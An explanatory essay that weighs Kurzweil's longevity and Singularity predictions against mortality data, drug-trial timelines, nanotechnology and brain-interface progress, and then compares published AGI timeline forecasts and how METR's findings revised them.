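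In American life tables, a man of 60 can expect 21.79 more years and a man of 61 can expect 21.04, according to 24 Kanal's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*. Medicine would have to add nine months during that year to keep his remaining years from falling. Kurzweil's target is a little higher, a full year added for each year that passes. He says research already gives people back about four months a year, and he has predicted that it will reach a full year by 2029. Nautilus gives his date as 2030, and Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports the latest version as 2032.

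An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, a rise of about 9% a year. To cancel that rise, medicine would have to cut the risk at every age by about 8.3% every year. A man of 60 would then keep his present risk of roughly 1.3% a year and live about 75 more years on average. By comparison, *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, puts the recent fall in cancer death rates at about 2% a year.

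### What mortality records show

In 2002 Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that women's life expectancy in whichever country led at the time had risen by three months a year for 160 years. Later studies find that progress has slowed. In 2024 Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that life expectancy in eight long-lived countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019. That is about 2.7 months a year, well short of Kurzweil's four.

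*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that in the populations Olshansky studied, which also included the United States, only 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born now would reach 100 at current death rates. Each extra year of life expectancy also requires a larger reduction in deaths than the one before. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require 9.5% fewer deaths, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would require 20.3% fewer.

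Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, followed people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Between the 1900 and 1938 birth years, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Under six forecasting methods, the gain falls to 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000, and no birth year in that range reaches an average of 100.

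In Switzerland, which often has the highest life expectancy, 54% of the slowdown came from children under five. So few children that young now die that medicine can't save many more. This part of the slowdown is already in the records. The rest is less certain, because some of the forecasting methods gave figures that were too low when Andrade and colleagues tested them on people born between 1919 and 1938.

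*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compared 450 regions of Western Europe. The table shows how many days life expectancy rose each year.

| | 1992–1999 | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Men, all regions | 101 | 65 |
| Men, leading tenth of regions | 90 | 77 |
| Women, all regions | 72 | 40 |
| Women, leading tenth of regions | 60 | 44 |

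Bonnet and colleagues call the gains in the leading regions remarkably stable. That overstates their stability, since women's gains there fell by more than a quarter. The average region did worse, though. The slowdown was linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which became more common in large parts of Germany and France. People in other regions did better with much the same medicine, so a biological limit isn't the main cause of Europe's slowdown. But even 77 days is only about a fifth of a year, so matching the best regions wouldn't bring escape velocity.

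### Treating ageing itself

Longevity researchers mostly accept these figures but object to the conclusion. Olshansky's team called radical life extension "implausible" in this century. De Grey replied that the data show only that large gains need a breakthrough against ageing, not that such a breakthrough is implausible. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health that past data can't tell us whether the present limit can be broken. Olshansky's team itself wrote that its limits "are not brick walls". The objection is good, because a forecast based on past death rates can't include the effects of a kind of treatment nobody has had yet.

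There is some evidence that such treatments are possible. Amodei notes that drugs can extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. Exame's *Até quantos anos o ser humano pode viver?* (2026) describes a 2026 model in which people would live to a median age of 146 to 194 if mutations in their body cells were the only remaining cause of ageing. But this scenario is hypothetical, and the model doesn't explain how to remove the other causes.

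The results in people are much weaker. No drug has yet been shown to extend life in healthy people, according to Newsbomb's *Μπορεί οι σημερινοί κάτω των 50 να ζήσουν πολύ περισσότερο*. A trial that began in 2026 is mainly testing the safety of a treatment meant to restore damaged cells in the optic nerve by changing how their genes are regulated. In the earlier CALERIE trial, volunteers ate less for two years. One DNA-based measure of ageing slowed by 2–3%, while two others showed no significant improvement.

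Researchers need such measures because they can't wait decades to see how long people live. The geneticist Steve Horvath, who developed the first widely used "ageing clock", told Time he has no doubt people will live to 150, but Fox News' *Could humans live to be 150 years old?* notes that he gave no date. If a clock reliably predicted lifespan, a trial could take a few years. The conflicting results from CALERIE suggest the clocks aren't reliable enough yet.

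Even some optimists expect a breakthrough well after Kurzweil's date. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that someone already alive would reach 150. Austad thinks he needs a breakthrough by about the middle of the century to win.

### Eroom's law and clinical trials

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. By 2010 a dollar of research produced about one-eightieth as many drugs as in 1950. Research productivity fell even though the tools got much better. During the 1980s and 1990s the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold.

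Scannell and colleagues gave several causes for the decline. New drugs have to beat a growing stock of good older ones, many of which are now cheap. Regulators have become more cautious after each safety scandal. Companies also spent too freely and relied too much on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single protein. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, partly because companies began to use genetic evidence to choose their targets and developed more drugs for rare diseases.

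A drug that looks good in the laboratory then goes through three phases of trials in people. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, published these averages for 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | What it tests | Average time | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, usually in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
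| Phase 3 | Benefit and side effects, in hundreds or thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | Whether regulators accept the evidence | 1.3 years | 91% |

Drugs take 10.5 years to get from phase 1 to the market, and about 8% of those that start reach patients. At that pace, a treatment for ageing that entered phase 1 today would reach the market in 2037. Kurzweil's date of 2032 therefore requires either much faster trials or a drug already partway through them.

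### Drugs designed with AI

Kurzweil expects simulated biology to change this. He told Science Friday that researchers had worked out about 170,000 protein shapes by hand before Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 got 200 million "exactly correct". AlphaFold was a great advance, but "exactly correct" overstates its accuracy, since the program marks many parts of its predictions as uncertain. Researchers who know a protein's shape also still have to find out whether blocking it will help a patient. Scannell pointed out that finding a protein's structure by X-ray already took about a thousandth of the labour it had fifty years earlier, yet drug research had become less productive.

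The best-known AI-designed drug is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule, and had a candidate in about 18 months, a stage that often takes several years. In a phase 2 trial published in June 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, and their confidence intervals overlapped. The result came more than three years after the first human dose.

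Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has gone further. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda announced that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. But in 2025 Recursion, an AI-based company, dropped its drug for a disease of blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up showed no lasting benefit.

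Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that, by 2023, 21 of 24 drugs discovered with AI had passed phase 1 trials and 4 of 10 had passed phase 2. If those rates held and the later stages went as usual, about 18% of such drugs would reach patients instead of 8%. Ten phase 2 results are far too few to rely on, but the pattern is plausible. AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, which helps most in phase 1, while phase 2 tests whether the idea behind the drug was right.

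### Decades of biology in five to ten years

Amodei makes the strongest case that medicine could still change quickly. He assumes "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that can direct laboratory work. He thinks that in the 5 to 10 years after such a system exists, it could produce 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology.

He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing cells, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to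 turn it into a tool for editing genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

This is reasonable evidence that biology has missed opportunities, but it doesn't establish the factor of ten. Researchers who have made one discovery also get more money, better equipment and stronger students, which would help them make another regardless of their skill. AI would also need people or robots to do the laboratory work, and in the 2025 laboratory trial, novices who had AI help were no more likely to complete all their tasks than novices without it.

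Amodei himself lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Better prediction would help much more with some than with others.

| Limiting factor | Example in medicine | What better prediction could do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells grow and animals age at their own pace | Make some experiments unnecessary, but not speed up the rest |
| Need for data | Measurements of proteins are noisy and miss a lot | Little, until someone makes better measurements |
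| Intrinsic complexity | A change in one part of metabolism affects many others | Help to foresee some effects, and so avoid some failed trials |
| Constraints from humans | Safety rules, consent and bureaucracy | Give regulators reasons to accept smaller or fewer trials |
| Physical laws | Signals and molecules can move only so fast | Nothing |

Because of these limits, he doubts that AI could produce 100 years of progress in a single year. But he thinks a drug could go through trials in about a year, because trials are slow mainly when drugs barely work. Statistics support him. A standard formula gives the number of deaths a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect:

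deaths needed = 31.4 ÷ (ln h)²

Here h is the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. To detect the effect of a drug that halves the death rate, a trial needs about 65 deaths. If the drug worked immediately, a trial of 10,000 people aged 60 would reach that number within a year. For a drug that lowers the death rate by 8%, roughly the yearly gain that escape velocity requires, a trial needs about 4,500 deaths, or some 60,000 people followed for five years. Amodei's other example, the Covid vaccines that regulators cleared in nine months, also had the advantage that infections appear within weeks. Harm from a treatment for ageing might take decades to appear, and predictions could not fully replace waiting to see whether it does.

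Faster discovery would increase the number of new treatments, but each would still have to go through trials. If discoveries became ten times as common in 2030 but trials still took a decade, patients would see little change until about 2040. They would then get new treatments at up to ten times the old rate, if there were enough volunteers to test them all. This would be far too late for Kurzweil's 2032 prediction but could still transform medicine by 2045. Amodei guesses that the human lifespan could double to 150 and that escape velocity might follow, but says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

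### Molecular assemblers

In *The Conversation*, a 2016 interview, Kurzweil called medical nanorobots "a 2030 scenario" and said detailed designs for them existed. The designs follow the work of the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers". These would be machines about the size of a large molecule that could build things, including copies of themselves, by putting reactive molecules exactly where they are needed.

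The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. To control a chemical reaction, a machine has to control all the atoms around the one it is placing. It would need many "fingers", which would be too fat to fit because they are also made of atoms. The fingers would also be sticky, since the atom being placed might bond to one and not come off. Smalley added that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make 12 grams of carbon, so the plan depends on assemblers that copy themselves.

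Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He pointed to ribosomes, molecular machines that already build proteins in cells by bringing whole molecules together in the right position. In a 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which rules out making most of the hard materials Drexler wanted. Drexler said his machines would work without water, by mechanical positioning alone. They never agreed on whether dry, mechanical chemistry could work for more than a few reactions. Also in 2003, Japanese researchers used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. This showed that such chemistry is possible in at least one case, but the microscope was a large machine in a vacuum, and moving single atoms is far from general manufacturing.

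The physicist Richard Jones offers a different objection in *Against Transhumanism* (2016). He accepts that living cells prove nanotechnology possible, but argues that they work because they are nothing like tiny factory machines. At this scale, water is as thick as treacle, surfaces stick together, and water molecules constantly collide with everything. In one second, these collisions typically move a particle 100 nanometres wide by several micrometres, dozens of times its own width. Rigid gears and arms would have to resist these effects, whereas proteins are soft and use the random motion to fold, assemble and move. Jones therefore expects advanced nanotechnology to look more like biology, and thinks nobody has a credible route from present science to Drexler's machines. He also argues that technological progress depends on what people choose to fund, rather than happening by itself.

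The record so far fits Jones's argument, though the argument doesn't prove that hard nanomachines are impossible. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester built a molecular machine that joins amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does. It took about 12 hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds around 20 a second. In 2018 researchers folded DNA into tubes that opened inside tumours in mice and released a protein that clots blood, cutting off the tumours' supply. The fatty particles that carry the RNA in Covid vaccines, which are the nanotechnology most people have received, are simpler still. All of these are soft, and none can navigate, compute or copy itself. Better prediction of how proteins fold could speed up this kind of work a good deal, but building a general assembler would still require an experiment that nobody knows how to do.

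### Brain interfaces

Kurzweil planned to use nanorobots to connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to the cloud in the 2030s. MIT Sloan reports that he expects this to more than triple the number of processing modules a brain can use. The Argentine broadcaster C5N later gave a timeline with ordinary brain interfaces in the 2030s and the nanorobots in the 2040s and 2050s.

More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into signals in the hearing nerve, and well over 100,000 have brain stimulators, mostly for Parkinson's disease. Far fewer have implants that read intentions from the brain. By the end of 2023, 67 people had taken part in trials of such devices, according to one review. Elon Musk's company Neuralink began implanting its device in people in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later. Its rival Synchron, which threads its device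 through a blood vessel instead of opening the skull, had implanted ten people by 2025.

Most of these people are paralysed, and they use the implants to move a cursor, type, speak or control a robotic arm. Neuralink's first patient reached 8 bits a second when selecting squares on a screen, close to the 10 or so that people reach with a mouse. In 2024, doctors in California reported that a man with motor neurone disease had spoken through a computer at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5% of the words correct. Another group had reached 78 words a minute in 2023, with more mistakes. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. C5N reports that in 2026 people with paralysis controlled a digital figure's speech and gestures at the same time.

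These achievements only restore abilities that healthy people already have. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people's deliberate actions, from typing to solving puzzles, convey only about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in about a billion. If that is right, a healthy person couldn't communicate much faster through an implant that reads intentions than with a keyboard. To multiply intelligence, a computer would have to take part in the thinking itself, and neuroscientists don't know which signals it would need to exchange with the brain.

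It would probably also need far more connections. Neuralink's first implants had 1,024 electrodes, and the cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from 1,024 to a thousandth of the cortex would take about a century. Neuralink's target of 25,000 electrodes by 2028 implies a doubling every ten months, which would reach that level around 2036 if it continued.

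Faster chips and better decoding software can't remove the medical obstacles to that growth. Most of the fine threads in Neuralink's first patient slipped out of place within weeks, and scar tissue can weaken an implant's signals over the years. Surgeons can only learn how long a new design lasts by leaving it in people's heads. People who can't speak have good reason to accept those risks, but healthy people have less reason to, since they can already use the same AI on a phone.

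## What forecasters now expect

Forecasters' median dates for AI matching or replacing people range from 2027 to 2098. (The median is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance.) Much of this gap exists because forecasters were asked about very different events, so it overstates how much they disagree about AI itself.

### The current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's latest dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, according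 to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Anyone can submit forecasts on Metaculus.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on a mathematical model and its members' judgement. Its August forecasts are in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and its November revision is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

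| Forecaster | Date asked | Event | Median | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
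| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes four tests | August 2028 | None |
| Kurzweil | 1999, repeated in 2024 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 (a single date) | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "General AI": one system passes four harder tests | October 2032 | None |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
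| Kurzweil | 2005, repeated in 2024 | The Singularity | 2045 (a single date) | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 | None |

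The event in the first row compares AI working alone with programmers working without AI. A company could reach that point and still get its best results from using both. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is much stricter. The AI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation.

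One of Metaculus's tests for "weakly general AI" is a version of the Winograd schema challenge, which language models had mostly solved by 2019. To count as "general AI", a system has to assemble a model car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that building the car could take longer than automating remote office work, because robotics is less advanced. A system could also pass all the tests without being able to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea.

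### Why the dates can't be averaged

AI Impacts' two dates show how much the wording of a question matters. The researchers it surveyed expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042, but not every occupation until 2098. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it is 56 years later.

Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both versions of the question tell people to consider what is feasible, whether or not employers do it. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. One plausible cause is that the occupation version first asks people to give dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and to name a job they expect to be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon's whole day may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

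The gap was even larger in the previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers and reported medians of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A year earlier, the median for occupations had been 2164. Researchers who had thought hard about the question would be unlikely to move their answer by 48 years in one year. The average of the two latest dates is 2070, but it is not a forecast of either event, and it would change if AI Impacts asked more people one version of the question.

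Even specialists mix up the definitions. For the earlier date, AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, instead describes it as the date when machines can do most professions as well as a typical person, which would make the 69-year gap look reasonable.

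Forecast dates also depend on what the forecast assumes. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Their median date of 2050 assumes that it does arrive before 2100, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. Based on their other answers, that chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

Some researchers think AGI already exists under an easier definition. In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published on AI, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. 22% of respondents said it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and averaging these answers with the Institute's 2050 would mean very little because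 the definitions differ.

### Revisions after METR's report

All the surveys in the table came before November 2026, when METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher (the table's second row) would arrive before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. In November all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

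Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They looked for the mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They then ran it again, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. This is a reasonable way to update a model, but its forecasts for the following year deserve less trust because it had given this speed-up such a low probability.

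They also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing promising ideas, gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of work Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The dates agree fairly well, but these methods rely heavily on Anthropic's data, so an error in it could affect several of them at once.

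In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone deliberately slowed development. He thinks people who changed their minds a lot after the report should have done so months earlier, because the companies had already been saying much the same about themselves.

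### Forecasts that were too slow

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving the gold-level result it reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One surprise among 172 questions is weak evidence, but later forecasts have erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

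In spring 2026 the Institute asked its panel how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. It was then 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already most of the increase the forecasters had expected over roughly eight months.

The experts also gave 2030 as their median for an 80% horizon of eight hours. The superforecasters chose 2028 and the public chose 2037. The experts' two answers imply that the horizon would more than double in eight months and then take at least three years to more than double again. They may expect a sharp slowdown after 2026, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

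Some forecasters who follow AI closely also guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The following month Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She argued that very long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, so agents that can reliably do two weeks' work might make progress on projects of any size. But she doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project could take two months. Both forecasts will be hard to score because METR can't reliably measure horizons that long.

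### A scenario that was too fast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment by two of the scenario's authors, compared the real and predicted pace of progress for each quantity in the forecast. It estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August.

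Some predictions were much closer than others. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Faulty tests in the benchmark may account for some of the shortfall. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall grade also depends on how the scores are combined. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories raises it from 65% to 75%. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

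Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The scenario's forecasters themselves estimated that AI had sped up AI research by only 17% as much as they had predicted. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. *Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside reader, found the scenario's mid-2025 predictions only about a month early, though these were the easiest to check.

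In November the authors calculated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. In February this had been one of their least accurate predictions. A new source of evidence may explain part of the change, but a grade that can change this much in nine months is a poor basis for correcting their later dates.

Progress could be slower than in the scenario without being slower than its forecasters expected. They wrote about 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from fully automated programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, still well ahead of Kurzweil's timetable.

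### What fast and slow forecasters believe

Forecasters disagree most about whether AI's contribution to research compounds. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programming at AI companies twice as fast and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months. He thought an automated programmer would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. For that, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and so gives a date of May 2028.

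| Assumption changed | Date of the automated programmer |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| AI makes programming only 1.2 times as fast today | May 2029 |
| The gain doubles every year | November 2030 |
| The gain grows by 1 each year, without compounding | 2044 |

The best estimate from METR's second programming trial was that AI made returning programmers about 1.2 times as fast. Using that figure in the forecast would delay the date by only a year. Someone who agreed with Kokotajlo about everything AI can do now, but thought the gains don't compound, would put the date about 16 years later.

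Forecasters who expect fast progress also disagree with those who expect slow progress about how well benchmarks represent real work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. He had expected them to be 4 times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thinks horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap isn't growing quickly. Naam, who compares 80% horizons, thinks OpenAI's 33-fold gap is growing.

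If horizons double every four months on real work too, a threefold gap means a delay of about six months, and even a 33-fold gap means about 20 months. Naam's case for much slower progress therefore depends on the gap continuing to grow.

Forecasters who expect compute and staff to grow more slowly give later dates, but only for events that are still some way off. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in February, the period from automated programming to superintelligence moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The delay could be decades if the missing step is a new idea. Lifland's August forecast allows for such a delay, giving the automated programmer a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

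Others expect capable AI soon but think people will adopt it slowly. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it will be doing half of those jobs within ten years after that. Simply adding the medians gives 2044, close to Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. But AI could have large effects without being able to do all these jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have a median date of 2050 for AGI, but they give a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity by 2040.

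### What surveys can show

A survey shows what a group of people believed on a certain date, and the group is often unusual. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. Its researchers think the sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. The answers were also old by the time they were published. When people gave them, the best model METR had measured had a 50% horizon of 40 minutes.

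The survey's dates are probably later because company staff are missing from it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, so they may know more. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take such jobs, and interviews can't separate the two explanations.

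Many forecasters who publish detailed dates know and influence one another. Kokotajlo chose his five-month doubling time partly because he respects Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others for comments. Exchanging drafts probably improves each forecast, but it also makes five similar dates from this group much weaker evidence than five independent ones.

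Money and politics can also affect forecasts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". A company raising money benefits when investors expect its product to transform the economy. The AI Futures Project calls for a pause in the same post as its November forecast, and short timelines make a pause seem more urgent. Its members may well want a pause because they believe the dates, so their motive is a reason to check the argument rather than to dismiss it.

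Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", which Amodei describes as smarter than Nobel Prize winners, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood's post gives the company some credit for making a forecast that people can soon check, tries to make it precise enough to test, and argues that it will probably fail. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in November 2026 that METR had found AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.
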